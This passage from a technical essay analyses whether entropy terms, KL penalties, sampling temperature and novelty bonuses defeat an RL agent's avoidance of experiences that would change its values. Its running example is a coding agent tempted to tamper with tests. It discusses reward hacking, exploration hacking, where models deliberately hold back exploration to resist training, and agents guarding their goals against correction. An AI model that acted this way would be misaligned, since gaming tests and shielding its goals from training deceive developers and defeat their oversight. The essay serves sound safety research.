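# Exploration Bonuses, Entropy Terms and Sampling Temperature: Do They Undo an Agent's Avoidance of Value-Changing Experiences?

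## How avoiding an experience can protect an agent's values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that scored well become more likely. Developers use this method to train game-playing programs and robots, and in the later stages of training large language models.

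Suppose an agent learns only from what it does and encounters, and has good dispositions early on. Suppose also that one available act would earn a high reward but change what the agent pursues. As long as the agent avoids that act, it never receives the reward that would change it. People who refuse a first cigarette protect themselves in much the same way. However, training usually includes exploration, because an agent that only repeats its habits may never find anything better. Developers make the agent do things it would not otherwise choose by adding randomness to its actions or rewarding it for novelty. This can lead the agent into the situations its dispositions had kept it out of. How strongly exploration has this effect depends on what was keeping the agent away.

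### How reward changes a policy

An agent's policy gives the probability that it will take each action in each situation. Suppose a coding agent receives a broken program and a set of automatic tests. It can repair the program, or it can tamper with the tests so that they always pass. Repairs sometimes fail, so they earn an average reward of 0.6, while tampering always earns 1. The developers want repairs, so tampering is reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. After early training on honest repairs, the agent's probability of tampering is 1 in 10,000.

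Many agents also have a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a state or an action. For the coding agent, the correct estimates would be 0.6 for repairing and 1 for tampering, but its estimates may be wrong.

Policy-gradient methods, the family most common in language-model training, change the policy directly. In the simplest version the agent keeps a score θ for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each action's probability π proportional to e^θ. After the agent takes action a and receives reward R, the scores change as follows:

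θ(a) ← θ(a) + η · (1 − π(a)) · R

θ(b) ← θ(b) − η · π(b) · R, for every other action b

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Suppose η is 1 and the coding agent makes a repair that earns the average reward of 0.6. The score for repairing rises by 0.0001 × 0.6, or 0.00006, and the score for tampering falls by the same amount. The reward of 1 for tampering affects the scores only in an episode where the agent tampers, which raises the tampering score by 0.9999. Averaged over many episodes, the updates raise the tampering score, but every increase comes from the one episode in 10,000 in which the agent tampers.

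An act that the agent never takes therefore never receives direct reinforcement, but avoiding the act does not block the indirect effects of training. Quintin Pope, commenting on an essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, pointed out that if the agent does not explore in some direction, there is no gradient in that direction. Oliver Sourbut added in the same thread that a neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so rewarding one act can also reinforce a similar act that the agent has never tried. If the coding agent earns reward for small shortcuts, such as writing a program that returns the expected answer without computing it, tampering may become more likely too. Matthew Gray went further, arguing that if some of a network's weights already govern how hard it pursues reward, training can strengthen them without any new outward act.

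How long the direct route stays blocked depends on the probability of tampering. If that probability stays at p per attempt, the chance of at least one case in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 in 10,000, the chance of no tampering is about 90% over 1,000 attempts and about 37% over 10,000, and tampering is almost certain within 100,000. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to language models. Softmax gives some positive probability to every finite output that the generation rules permit, but an output with a probability far below 1/n is unlikely to appear in a training run that draws n samples.

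Repeated repairs also make tampering less likely. With the update above and a learning rate of 1, a run of 10,000 repairs without any tampering would lower the probability of tampering from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 22,000. (Practical algorithms usually subtract a baseline, roughly the reward the agent normally gets, and this removes most of the effect.) The decline does not make the agent permanently safe, at least in the simplest setting. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies this update in bandit problems, where the agent faces the same choice over and over, and assumes that no two options have the same average reward. It proves that, for any constant learning rate, the probability of the action with the highest average reward is certain to approach 1 in the long run. As one action takes over under softmax, the combined probability of the others shrinks no faster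 than 1/t, where t counts the attempts. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the agent must sooner or later try something else.

If the coding agent's choice were a bandit problem, then, the agent would eventually settle on tampering, but this could take a very long time. In simulations with four actions, Mei and colleagues found that at a learning rate of 100, one run in ten was still far from the best action after a million steps, and at 1,000, three in ten were. They also point to more aggressive policy-gradient methods that, with constant learning rates, can repeat one action forever. So a low probability of tampering protects the agent for a time, and how long depends on both the algorithm and the agent.

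### What convergence theorems assume

Convergence theorems give conditions under which a learning algorithm ends up with the policy that earns the most reward. They seem to rule out an agent that permanently avoids a high-reward action, but Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that these conditions fail in the real world.

Turner's example is value iteration, a method that keeps a table with a value estimate for every state and repeatedly passes information from each state to its neighbours. Suppose that reaching some distant state gives a reward of 100, and that each further step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward by 0.9. The first pass gives the state next to it a value of 100, the second gives the state before that 90, and the third gives the one before that 81. If the distant state is a supply of very rewarding drugs on the other side of the world, enough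 passes will carry its discounted value back to the agent's current state, and the best policy according to the table will be to go and get them. The method updates every state, whether or not the agent has visited it, so the agent's choices cannot prevent this.

A real agent has to explore to learn what its actions do. Turner observes that an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself, so no sensible general-purpose agent will explore that way. Turner writes that a person's learning algorithm "doesn't force you to try drugs", and concludes that the theorems are not relevant to such agents, even in spirit.

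For problems with many states, the mathematics supports the argument. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that softmax policies converge in such problems under an assumption called "sufficient exploration", which requires the agent to have a positive chance of being in every state, whatever policy it follows. An agent that can keep itself out of some state breaks that assumption. The later bandit result counts against the argument, because it shows that the agent finds the best action with no exploration beyond the policy's own randomness. "Even in spirit" is therefore too strong. Turner's argument is good where the avoided situation lies behind several choices, where a mistake can end the agent, or where training stops long before the theorems' limit. It is weaker where the agent faces one choice millions of times.

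In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay's claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy from the rewards received and build no explicit model of the environment. A later comment in the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?* disputes even this narrower claim, because training with a model-free method can produce a network that does model-based learning internally. Such a network may well pursue reward, and it could work out that an act it has never tried would be rewarded.

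### Avoidance on purpose

An agent can know that an experience would be rewarding without wanting to have it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) explains this by describing agents with two learning processes. One updates the agent's picture of the world. For example, someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda learns a fact but keeps the same desires. The other updates the desires themselves in response to reward, as when someone enjoys a new activity and then wants to do it again. An agent with both processes can learn from a description that an experience would be rewarding, foresee that having it would change what the agent wants, and decline.

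An agent can protect its values by avoiding situations that it expects would change its desires in ways it does not want. Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. The exploration is incomplete because there are situations the agent has never been in, as is true of every agent outside a toy problem, and deliberate because the agent stays out of them to prevent the change. Byrnes gives the example of never having smoked for fear of addiction. Such avoidance requires foresight and some understanding by the agent of itself and its situation.

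Jacob Cannell raised an objection in the comments on Turner's essay before Byrnes wrote this account. He argued that an agent able to predict the effects of its own updates must also be able to predict the reward, and that any sensible agent with such a model would go and collect it. Turner replied that people noticed that indulging a vice leads to more of it long before anyone knew about reward circuits in the brain, and that a crude model like this is enough to avoid the vice. The disagreement is about what the agent's plans aim at. Cannell is right if they aim at reward, but if they aim at working programs, the reward for tampering gives the agent no reason to tamper, and the expected change in its aims gives it a reason not to.

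Byrnes expects capable agents to resist changes to their desires as a strong default, since someone who wants a project to succeed has reason to stay the kind of person who will finish it. But people often welcome the way their desires change over the decades, and Byrnes takes this as proof that a smart, self-aware agent could too.

Byrnes points out that avoidance is good for the programmer when it protects desires the programmer likes from corruption, and bad when it protects desires the programmer dislikes from correction. The mechanism is the same in both cases, so exploration that undoes avoidance hurts the programmer of the honest coding agent but helps the programmer of an agent that began with bad aims. Researchers who worry about the bad case speak of exploration hacking, and the worry has some basis in current systems. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking*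 that frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back their exploration when they know enough about their training.

Foresight also takes time to develop, so early in training an agent has only its habits and surroundings to protect it. Turner says developers should keep an AI's reward button out of its reach until it can model the effects of pressing it, and compares this to keeping cocaine out of a crib.

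### Three forms of avoidance

Quite different mechanisms inside the coding agent can produce the same observed tampering rate of 1 in 10,000, and exploration does not affect them all in the same way.

The agent may simply have a low probability of tampering, without any aversion to it. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a small language model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for instance 4, 5, 7 and 9 to make 24. They grouped the valid solutions by their first number and first operation. As training went on, the model almost stopped beginning some kinds of solution that would have worked. On its own, the trained model completed solutions of these neglected kinds at a rate of 0.018, which rose to 0.212 when the researchers supplied just the opening. The model could still finish such solutions but rarely started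 them. Those openings didn't threaten the model's aims; training had reinforced other openings, and the neglected ones received less and less of the learning signal. Nothing in this kind of avoidance resists added randomness, which only has to make the agent choose the opening.

A low estimate in the value function works differently. Suppose that the agent chooses by comparing estimates and has somehow come to rate tampering at 0.2 and repairing at 0.6. It repairs. The standard way of correcting such estimates, temporal-difference learning, works from experience:

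V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)]

When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it moves its estimate V(s) a fraction α of the way towards r + γV(s′), where γ is the discount factor. The agent therefore updates its estimates only for states it has visited. Its estimate of 0.2 for tampering is wrong, since tampering gives a reward of 1, but the error keeps the agent from tampering, which is the only experience that would correct it. Random action can correct the error by making the agent tamper, but a method that uses the estimates to decide what to explore may still avoid tampering.

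An agent that decides with foresight may avoid tampering even though it knows that tampering gives a reward of 1, so there may be no error to correct. Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, imagines an AI that learns early in training to value diamonds and later becomes able to predict how further training would change it. It rejects plans that would make it care less about diamonds because it foresees that they would lead to fewer diamonds. Better information about the reward would not weaken this refusal. Such an agent can also take the exploration method into account, for example by avoiding situations where a single random action could change its values. Turner's story also illustrates Byrnes's warning, because the AI keeps the aim its training gave it and kills everyone in the course of making diamonds.

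### The human-approval story

The most explicit argument that avoidance can survive exploration is a short story in the comments on Turner's essay. Daniel Filan wrote it to understand Turner's view, and Turner lightly edited and approved it, though neither offered it as proof that all will be well. In the story, developers train an agent with a reward of 1 when a human approves of its actions and 0 otherwise. By midway through training, approval has mostly followed honest and kind behaviour, so the agent cares about honesty and kindness and has no comparably strong wish to win approval by any means. Then it becomes clever enough to see that tricking the human would also earn approval, and that the reward would reinforce the trick. It decides to stay away from any action that would trick the human, so that training cannot turn it into an agent that deceives for approval.

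The story rests on two premises about exploration. The first is that random action is very unlikely to lead to deceiving the human, because deception takes enough separate steps or makes up a small enough part of what the agent could do. Filan has in mind epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent acts at random with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates best. The second premise is that cleverer methods, which focus on options that look promising, are also unlikely to lead to deception, because they have to judge promise by the agent's own value function, and this agent rates deception very low. The second premise therefore depends on whose estimates direct the search.

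Filan also gave a reason to doubt the story. Training in a complicated environment should reinforce a general habit of trying new things in case they turn out well, and that habit would push the agent towards some disguised form of manipulation. Turner thought experience would refine the habit into trying new things that would not obviously cause bad value drift (a change for the worse in what the agent pursues). Turner based this partly on a guess that people find it unpleasant to notice that their values have slipped, and was not very confident that this carries over to AI.

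Paul Christiano raised a deeper difficulty in the same thread. Incomplete exploration can teach an agent to want the completed task instead of the reward only if the two match almost perfectly in every situation the agent encounters, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden suggested that it might hold if reward and task agree almost exactly in ordinary situations, while a few special situations give very high reward with the task left undone. If small gaps between the two appear everywhere, the agent has no particular situations to avoid. Byrnes replied that a slightly higher reward does not determine which policy training selects, because other pressures in the algorithm can favour a different one. That is true, but the outcome then depends on details that nobody in the exchange could specify.

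The coding example favours this account because tampering is a distinct act, honest repairs earn reward, and the agent's early habits are good. But the 1-in-10,000 chance was calculated for an agent following its own policy, and developers rarely leave that policy alone. They flatten the agent's probabilities and reward it for variety and for reaching unfamiliar states. How much does each of these raise the chance that the agent tampers, and does it matter whether the agent had avoided tampering because of habit, a low estimate or foresight?

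## Entropy terms and sampling temperature

The entropy of a policy measures how evenly it spreads probability over the available actions:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) · ln π(a)

With two actions, entropy ranges from 0, when the agent always does the same thing, to ln 2 (about 0.69), when it does each half the time. The honest coding agent, which tampers once in 10,000 attempts, has an entropy of about 0.001. Training tends to lower entropy, and an agent with almost no entropy rarely tries anything but its usual action. Many developers therefore add an entropy term to the training objective, which rewards the policy for spreading probability across actions. They can also raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities when the agent chooses an action but doesn't change the objective. Neither method depends on what the agent has yet to learn.

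### What the entropy term makes optimal

With an entropy term, training maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(a) · R(a) + τ · H(π)

where R(a) is the average reward for action a and the coefficient τ sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. For an agent that makes a single choice, the best policy is

π*(a) = exp(R(a)/τ) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R/τ) over all the actions. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, prove a slightly more general version by rearranging the objective. The formula implies that R(a) = τ · ln π*(a) + τ · ln Z. Putting this in place of the reward gives

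J(π) = τ · ln Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*)

The last part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/π*(a)), which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Since Z does not depend on the policy, J is highest when π equals π*.

For the coding agent, repairs earn 0.6 on average and tampering earns 1. At τ = 0.1 the two weights are exp(6), about 403, and exp(10), about 22,026, so the optimal policy tampers 98% of the time. The agent's original tampering probability of 1 in 10,000 does not enter this calculation, so an honest agent and a habitual tamperer have the same optimum. A larger coefficient does not restore honesty, because it only brings the probabilities of the two actions closer together. At τ = 1 the optimal policy tampers 60% of the time, and as τ grows this share falls toward 50%.

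The reason is that an entropy term is a penalty for differing from the uniform policy, which gives each of the N actions a probability of 1/N. The KL divergence from that policy is

KL(π ‖ uniform) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) · N) = ln N − H(π)

so adding τ · H changes the objective in the same way as subtracting τ times this divergence, apart from a constant. The uniform policy has no dispositions, good or bad. The honest agent's divergence from it is about 0.69, which at τ = 0.1 costs the agent 0.07 in reward for being consistent. An agent that tampered 9,999 times in 10,000 would pay exactly the same.

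### Anchoring to a reference policy

Developers can penalize distance from some other policy instead. In language-model training the usual choice is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began, called the reference policy, and the cost of moving away from it is called a KL penalty. Writing π₀ for the reference policy and β for the coefficient, the same derivation gives

π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/β) / Z

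Here the agent's early dispositions do matter. In the formula, the reward gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of tampering by exp(0.4/β). At β = 0.1 the factor is about 55, which raises the odds from 1 in 10,000 to about 55 in 10,000. The optimal policy therefore tampers about 0.5% of the time, compared with 98% under an entropy term of the same strength.

| Coefficient (τ or β) | Tampering at the optimum, entropy term | Tampering at the optimum, KL penalty |
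|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 23% |
| 0.04 | 99.995% | 69% |
| 0.02 | almost 100% | 99.998% |

The KL penalty stops protecting the agent as β falls through a narrow range. Tampering passes 50% when 0.4/β exceeds ln 9,999, which happens when β falls below about 0.043. Stronger initial avoidance lowers this threshold slowly, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the initial tampering probability. If the agent had initially tampered once in a million attempts instead of once in 10,000, the threshold would still be about 0.029.

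Two analyses of language-model training reach the same conclusion in more general settings. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when β is small enough, any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the original model. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tracks the total probability of bad outputs when errors in the reward favour them. Without a KL penalty, that probability rises to 1. With any positive β, it settles below 1, but it can settle arbitrarily close to 1 if β is small enough.

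The reference policy also has to stay fixed. Suppose developers train to the optimum at β = 0.1, make the result the new reference policy and repeat the process. Each round multiplies the odds of tampering by 55, so the probability of tampering is 0.5% after the first round, 23% after the second and 94% after the third.

Some developers use no anchor. *Magistral* (2025), which describes how the French company Mistral trained its first reasoning model, reports that the team removed the KL penalty because the model moved far from the reference policy even with it, keeping a copy of the reference took computing power, and the penalty mainly hindered training. The team also tried a moving average of the model's own weights as the reference, but found it simpler to control entropy by other means. These are sensible reasons if the aim is a model that reasons in new ways. But if an agent's good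 habits lie in the reference policy, removing the penalty leaves no term in the objective that refers to them.

### Where training ends and how fast it gets there

With neither term, the optimum is 100% tampering, since any probability given to repairs lowers the average reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that the expected-reward objective itself creates the pressure to concentrate on one outcome, and that a KL penalty only opposes it. So an entropy term makes the final policy very slightly more honest, at 98% tampering instead of 100%, but it lowers the agent's chance of staying honest throughout a real training run. Without the term, reward can reinforce tampering only after the agent first tampers, which may take a very long time.

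An entropy term can act sooner. Many implementations calculate it from the policy's full list of probabilities, so that it changes the score of every action at every update, whether or not the agent has just taken that action. In a softmax policy the change is

θ(a) ← θ(a) − η · τ · π(a) · [ln π(a) + H(π)]

With η = 1 and τ = 0.1, the entropy term raises the honest agent's tampering score by about 0.000092 per update. In the simplest algorithm, an honest repair lowers it by only 0.00006, so tampering becomes more likely even during an unbroken run of repairs. If the algorithm subtracts a baseline that cancels the effect of ordinary repairs, the entropy term alone doubles the probability of tampering in roughly 2,800 attempts. The entropy term's effect is an exception to the rule that an act the agent never takes receives no direct reinforcement.

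Other implementations add the entropy term to the reward, giving the agent an extra −τ · ln π(a) for each action a. The average effect is the same, but it now occurs only when the agent tampers. The first case of tampering then receives a bonus of 0.92 for its rarity on top of the reward of 1, while a repair receives almost no bonus. The bonus for tampering shrinks as tampering becomes more common.

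An agent trained with a KL penalty starts at the reference policy, where the penalty and its gradient are both zero. Its first steps towards tampering are therefore as fast as they would be under reward alone. The penalty's pull back towards the reference policy then grows with the distance travelled in log-odds, until it balances the reward.

These calculations don't consider why the probability is low. If the agent avoids tampering because it underestimates the reward, the entropy term can end the avoidance by leading the agent to correct its estimate. Schulman and colleagues show that the same formula holds for an agent that acts on estimated rewards, and *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) identifies the result with an older strategy called Boltzmann exploration. The agent in the earlier example rates tampering at 0.2 and repairing at 0.6. At τ = 0.1 it tampers in 1.8% of attempts,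 and each of those attempts moves its estimate for tampering towards the true value of 1. Once the estimate is right, the agent tampers in 98% of attempts.

The entropy term depends only on an agent's probabilities, not on its reasons for them, so it still applies to an agent that avoids tampering through foresight. If the agent reasons in writing before it acts, the term also flattens the probabilities of the words in its reasoning.

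### Temperature

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Sampling at temperature T divides the scores by T first, which amounts to

π_T(a) ∝ π(a)^(1/T)

When there are only two options, sampling at temperature T raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. If we treat the coding agent's choice as a single decision with odds of tampering of 1 to 9,999, the odds become 1 to 464 at temperature 1.5, so the agent tampers about once in 465 attempts. At temperature 2 it tampers about once in 100. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance that it tampers at least once rises from about 10% at temperature 1 to 88% at 1.5 and practically 100% at 2.

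Unlike an entropy term, temperature changes only what the agent does, not which policy is optimal. If developers reset it to 1 before any training took place, the agent would again tamper once in 10,000 attempts. A higher temperature can have a lasting effect because it causes more tampering, and training can reinforce each instance.

Published training runs often sample at a temperature of 1.0, where sampling follows the policy exactly. The Mistral team used this temperature to train the smaller of its two models because lower temperatures gave too little diversity and higher ones gave incoherent text. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, also trained at 1.0 but tested their models at 0.6, which is common practice. Testing at a lower temperature makes rare misbehaviour harder to find. An act with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at temperature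 1 has a probability of about 1 in 4.6 million at 0.6, so a test at 0.6 would almost certainly miss an act that a long training run at temperature 1 is likely to reinforce.

Truncation can prevent tampering. Top-p sampling ranks the options by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, and samples only from that set. Repairing has a probability of 0.9999, so with p = 0.99 it fills the set by itself and the agent never tampers. If the software applies the temperature before it truncates, tampering stays outside the set up to a temperature of about 2.0 with p = 0.99, and about 3.1 with p = 0.95.

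Truncation therefore fully protects the agent's habits in this simple case, but it also fully blocks useful discoveries. Two things weaken this protection. First, an entropy term calculated over all the options keeps raising the tampering score even while truncation prevents tampering, and once the probability of tampering passes 1%, the agent can sample it. Second, a real language model truncates token by token, and the first tokens of a tampering attempt, such as a command to open the test file, may be ordinary enough to pass.

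Token-by-token choice raises a second problem, because raising the temperature favors a large group of unlikely options more than a single option with the same total probability. Suppose the model gives one sensible token a probability of 0.9999, and 150,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 1 in 10,000 equally. At temperature 1.5 their combined probability rises to about 10%, and at temperature 2 to about 79%. A single alternative that started at 1 in 10,000 would rise only to 0.2% and 1%. Most of the added randomness in this example would go to nonsense, which fits the incoherent text that the Mistral team saw.

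### Entropy terms in language-model training

Entropy falls sharply in practice. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition mathematics without an entropy term, and the average probability of its most likely next token soon rose to nearly 0.99. Published results from adding an entropy term, the obvious remedy, have been discouraging in language models.

The Mistral team trained a model with 3 billion parameters twice, using the same entropy coefficient. Entropy fell despite the entropy term when the training data were all mathematics, but rose out of control when the data mixed mathematics and code. The coefficient by itself is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will explore, and a setting tested on one kind of task may behave quite differently on another. The comparison covers one small model and measures only randomness, so it doesn't show whether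 the extra randomness on code included anything like tampering.

The team dropped the entropy term and instead raised the limit on how much one update can increase a sampled token's probability, relative to its previous value. This technique, called Clip-Higher, lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise further when those tokens lead to reward. The team kept the limit between 26% and 28% for its larger model, compared with a common value of 20%, and entropy stayed stable. Clip-Higher helps a rare token only after the model has produced it, so it does nothing for an act the agent never tries. Telling the model to "be as casual and as long as you want" also raised its entropy.

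*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning on language models, describes the same problem in two failed versions of a training run. It concludes that no fixed entropy bonus stays stable throughout training, because the pressure of reward changes. That pressure outweighs a small bonus, while a large one makes uncertainty the best way to score, so the model produces incoherent noise.

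In the simple theory, every coefficient has a definite optimal policy, but that policy can be useless. Suppose the coding agent can also write a million different worthless programs, each with a reward of 0. At τ = 0.1, each has a weight of exp(0) = 1, so their total weight is a million, compared with 22,026 for tampering and 403 for repairing. The optimal policy writes a worthless program 98% of the time. At τ = 0.05, the weight of tampering is about 485 million, and the optimal policy tampers 99.8% of the time. Halving the coefficient switches the agent from writing worthless programs to reward hacking, and it almost never makes an honest repair at either setting. The crossover, here at about 0.07, depends on the rewards and the number of worthless outputs, which both vary with the task. This may partly explain why one coefficient behaved so differently on Mistral's two datasets.

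A KL penalty avoids the problem because a sensible reference policy gives worthless programs very little probability. If their combined probability under that policy were 1 in 10,000, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy would produce a worthless program less than once in a million attempts.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, directly compared a KL penalty with an entropy term. They trained language models of three sizes to summarize online posts, using a reward model that predicts human preferences, and added one of the two terms to the reward. They divided the entropy term by the length of the summary because longer texts would otherwise have more total entropy. They looked for overoptimization, in which the predicted reward keeps rising while the summaries get worse.

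At a learning rate that worked well with the KL penalty, every run with an entropy term overoptimized, whatever the coefficient. Lower learning rates made training stable for the smallest model (1 billion parameters), but it did equally well with the entropy coefficient set to zero. The middle model (2.8 billion) overoptimized under all six coefficients. Entropy tended to rise in runs that overoptimized and fall in stable ones. When Çağatan and Akgün reversed the term's sign to reward low entropy, the smallest model no longer overoptimized at the higher learning rate, but the middle model still had no setting that worked.

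Their explanation matches the formulas. A KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference policy and pulls it back, whereas an entropy term does not depend on the reference policy. The evidence is limited to one task and one training run per setting, and the largest model behaved more like the smallest than the middle one, which may be chance. The evidence also concerns summaries that exploit a flawed reward model, rather than a distinct act that the agent had been avoiding. Still, it is evidence against the hope that an entropy term would guard against reward hacking by keeping the agent's options open.

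### Leakage into the tail

Two analyses from 2026 explain why entropy terms suit language models badly. Huang and colleagues begin with the number of actions. An agent playing an Atari video game has about ten, and a random one usually leads to another playable position. A language model chooses among about 150,000 tokens, and at most points in an answer only a handful make sense. An entropy term shifts a negligible amount of probability to each of the others, but the total can be substantial.

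The risk of an error grows with the length of the answer. If the model picks a nonsensical token with probability ε at each step, the chance that an answer of L tokens contains none is (1 − ε)^L. When ε is 1 in 1,000, about 60% of 512-token answers contain no nonsensical tokens, but only 1.7% of 4,096-token answers do.

Huang and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters by varying the maximum length of its answers. On mathematics problems, small entropy coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy with a 512-token limit, but every coefficient they tried reduced it with limits of 4,096 tokens and above. On the number puzzle Countdown, a coefficient of 0.01 reduced accuracy by 30 percentage points even with a 32-token limit. With a 512-token limit, it reduced accuracy by 64 points, from 64% without an entropy term to almost zero.

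They conclude that long reasoning becomes statistically impossible under an entropy term, but their own results are milder when the coefficient is small. At a coefficient of 0.001, with full-length answers, the smaller model lost 0.4 points on mathematics and 0.9 on Countdown, and a 7-billion-parameter model gained slightly on both. The survival formula also assumes that any odd token ruins the answer, although a model can sometimes notice a mistake and correct it. The argument holds for long answers under strong entropy terms, but weak terms have almost no effect.

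In a model with a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, Hu and colleagues found that on average fewer than five tokens had a probability above one in a million at any given step, so the tail contained nearly the whole vocabulary. They also point out that the entropy gradient contains the factor 1 + ln π, which is largest in magnitude for the least likely tokens and applies again at every step of the answer. In one of their runs, an entropy bonus turned the policy into the uniform distribution, the outcome expected in theory when the entropy term dominates.

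The factor overstates the push on any single token, as they partly acknowledge when they call it a measure of pressure on probabilities rather than of the real update. In a softmax policy, the change to a token's score is also multiplied by the token's probability, π. A token with a probability of one in a billion therefore gets a push about 44,000 times smaller than tampering gets at 1 in 10,000. The tail still matters because it contains so many tokens. A set of 150,000 such tokens would receive more than three times the total push that tampering does, although their combined probability is only one and a half times as large.

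To check whether the tail caused the harm, Hu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in three ways and tested it on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. It scored 57.9% without an entropy bonus, 53.2% with a bonus over the whole vocabulary, and 58.1% with the bonus restricted to the more likely tokens. Leaving out the tail removed the harm, as the theory predicts. But each problem is worth 3.3 points on this test, and they did not repeat the training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

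For the coding agent, the leakage makes an entropy term or a high temperature an unreliable way of producing tampering. To tamper, the agent has to find the tests, change them so that they pass, and leave everything else working. A random token in a program is far more likely to break it. The broken program earns no reward, and training makes whatever led to it less likely. The figures of 1 in 465 and 1 in 100 assumed a simple choice between repairing and tampering, so for a real language model they are better read as the chance of departing from its usual behavior than as the chance of completing the tampering. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field, make the related point that a model can vary its words a great deal and still follow the same strategy every time. They also found that developers have achieved strong results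 both with and without entropy bonuses.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, examined where a 7-billion-parameter model is naturally uncertain while it solves mathematics problems. Entropy was higher at words that direct the reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however", and in sentences where the model checks its work. After reinforcement learning, it was also higher in the sentences least like what the original model tended to write. These are correlations, but they suggest that not all of a model's randomness is noise, and that its natural uncertainty is concentrated where several continuations make sense.

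Cheng and colleagues built a training method on this finding. It reinforces tokens up to half again as strongly if the model was uncertain when it sampled them, but it does not reward uncertainty itself. A model trained this way would learn tampering faster if the tampering began at an uncertain moment and was rewarded.

The effect of extra randomness therefore depends largely on where tampering begins. After a failed repair, the agent may be choosing among several coherent next steps, such as trying again, looking at the tests or giving up. If it decides whether to tamper at a point like this, a little extra randomness can change the decision, and the agent can then use its ordinary competence to carry out the tampering. But the same randomness will mostly produce broken programs if tampering has to start with a very unlikely token.

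## Rewards for novelty and curiosity

Entropy terms and high temperatures push a coding agent toward everything it rarely does, and most of that is useless. A novelty bonus is more selective because it rewards states that the agent has seldom visited or cannot yet predict, and the bonus shrinks as those states become familiar. Common kinds of broken program soon lose their bonus, because the agent keeps writing them by accident. An act that the agent avoids stays novel, so the more consistently the agent has avoided it, the larger the bonus for doing it.

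### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus depends on N, the number of times the agent has taken an action in a given state. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a classic method in which the agent chooses the action with the highest total of

R̂(s, a) + γ · V(s′) + β/√N(s, a)

Here R̂ is the estimated reward, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and β sets the size of the bonus. The formula uses a square root because the uncertainty of an average over N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus is therefore largest where the agent's estimates are least reliable.

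After a million attempts, a coding agent that tampers once in 10,000 attempts has tampered about 100 times, so its next bonus is β/10. An agent that tampers once in a million attempts has tampered about once, so its next bonus is about β. The second agent's avoidance is 100 times stronger, and its bonus is ten times larger. With an entropy term included in the reward, at τ = 0.1, the same difference would raise the reward for tampering only from 0.92 to 1.38. But the count never goes down, so a count bonus does not come back once it is used up, while the entropy reward returns as soon as tampering becomes rare again.

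### How many visits the bonus can cause

Suppose the value function rates tampering c lower than repairing, and the agent has made so many repairs that their own bonus is negligible. The agent then tampers as long as β/√N is greater than c, which holds until N reaches about (β/c)². With c = 1, this limit is 4 visits if β = 2 and 100 visits if β = 10. If the bonus were β/N instead, the limit would be only β/c, or 10 visits in the second case.

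Bellemare and colleagues used a small bonus in their experiments, β/√(N + 0.01) with β = 0.05. The first visit to a new state earns 0.5, and the second earns about 0.05. The coding agent with the low estimate rates tampering at 0.2 and repairing at 0.6, so the gap c is 0.4. If its estimates stayed fixed, this bonus would make it tamper exactly once. If c were greater than 0.5, it would never tamper.

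But each visit moves a mistaken estimate toward the true reward, which is 1 for tampering. If the agent corrects a tenth of the error each time, it needs seven visits before it rates tampering above repairing. A bonus with β = 0.36 is enough to cause all seven, because the gap in estimated reward shrinks as the bonus fades. Against a fixed mark-down of 0.4, the same bonus would cause only the first visit. The limit of (β/c)² therefore protects an agent whose dislike persists after experience, perhaps because the agent foresees a cost that the reward leaves out, but it gives much less protection to an agent that has merely underestimated the reward.

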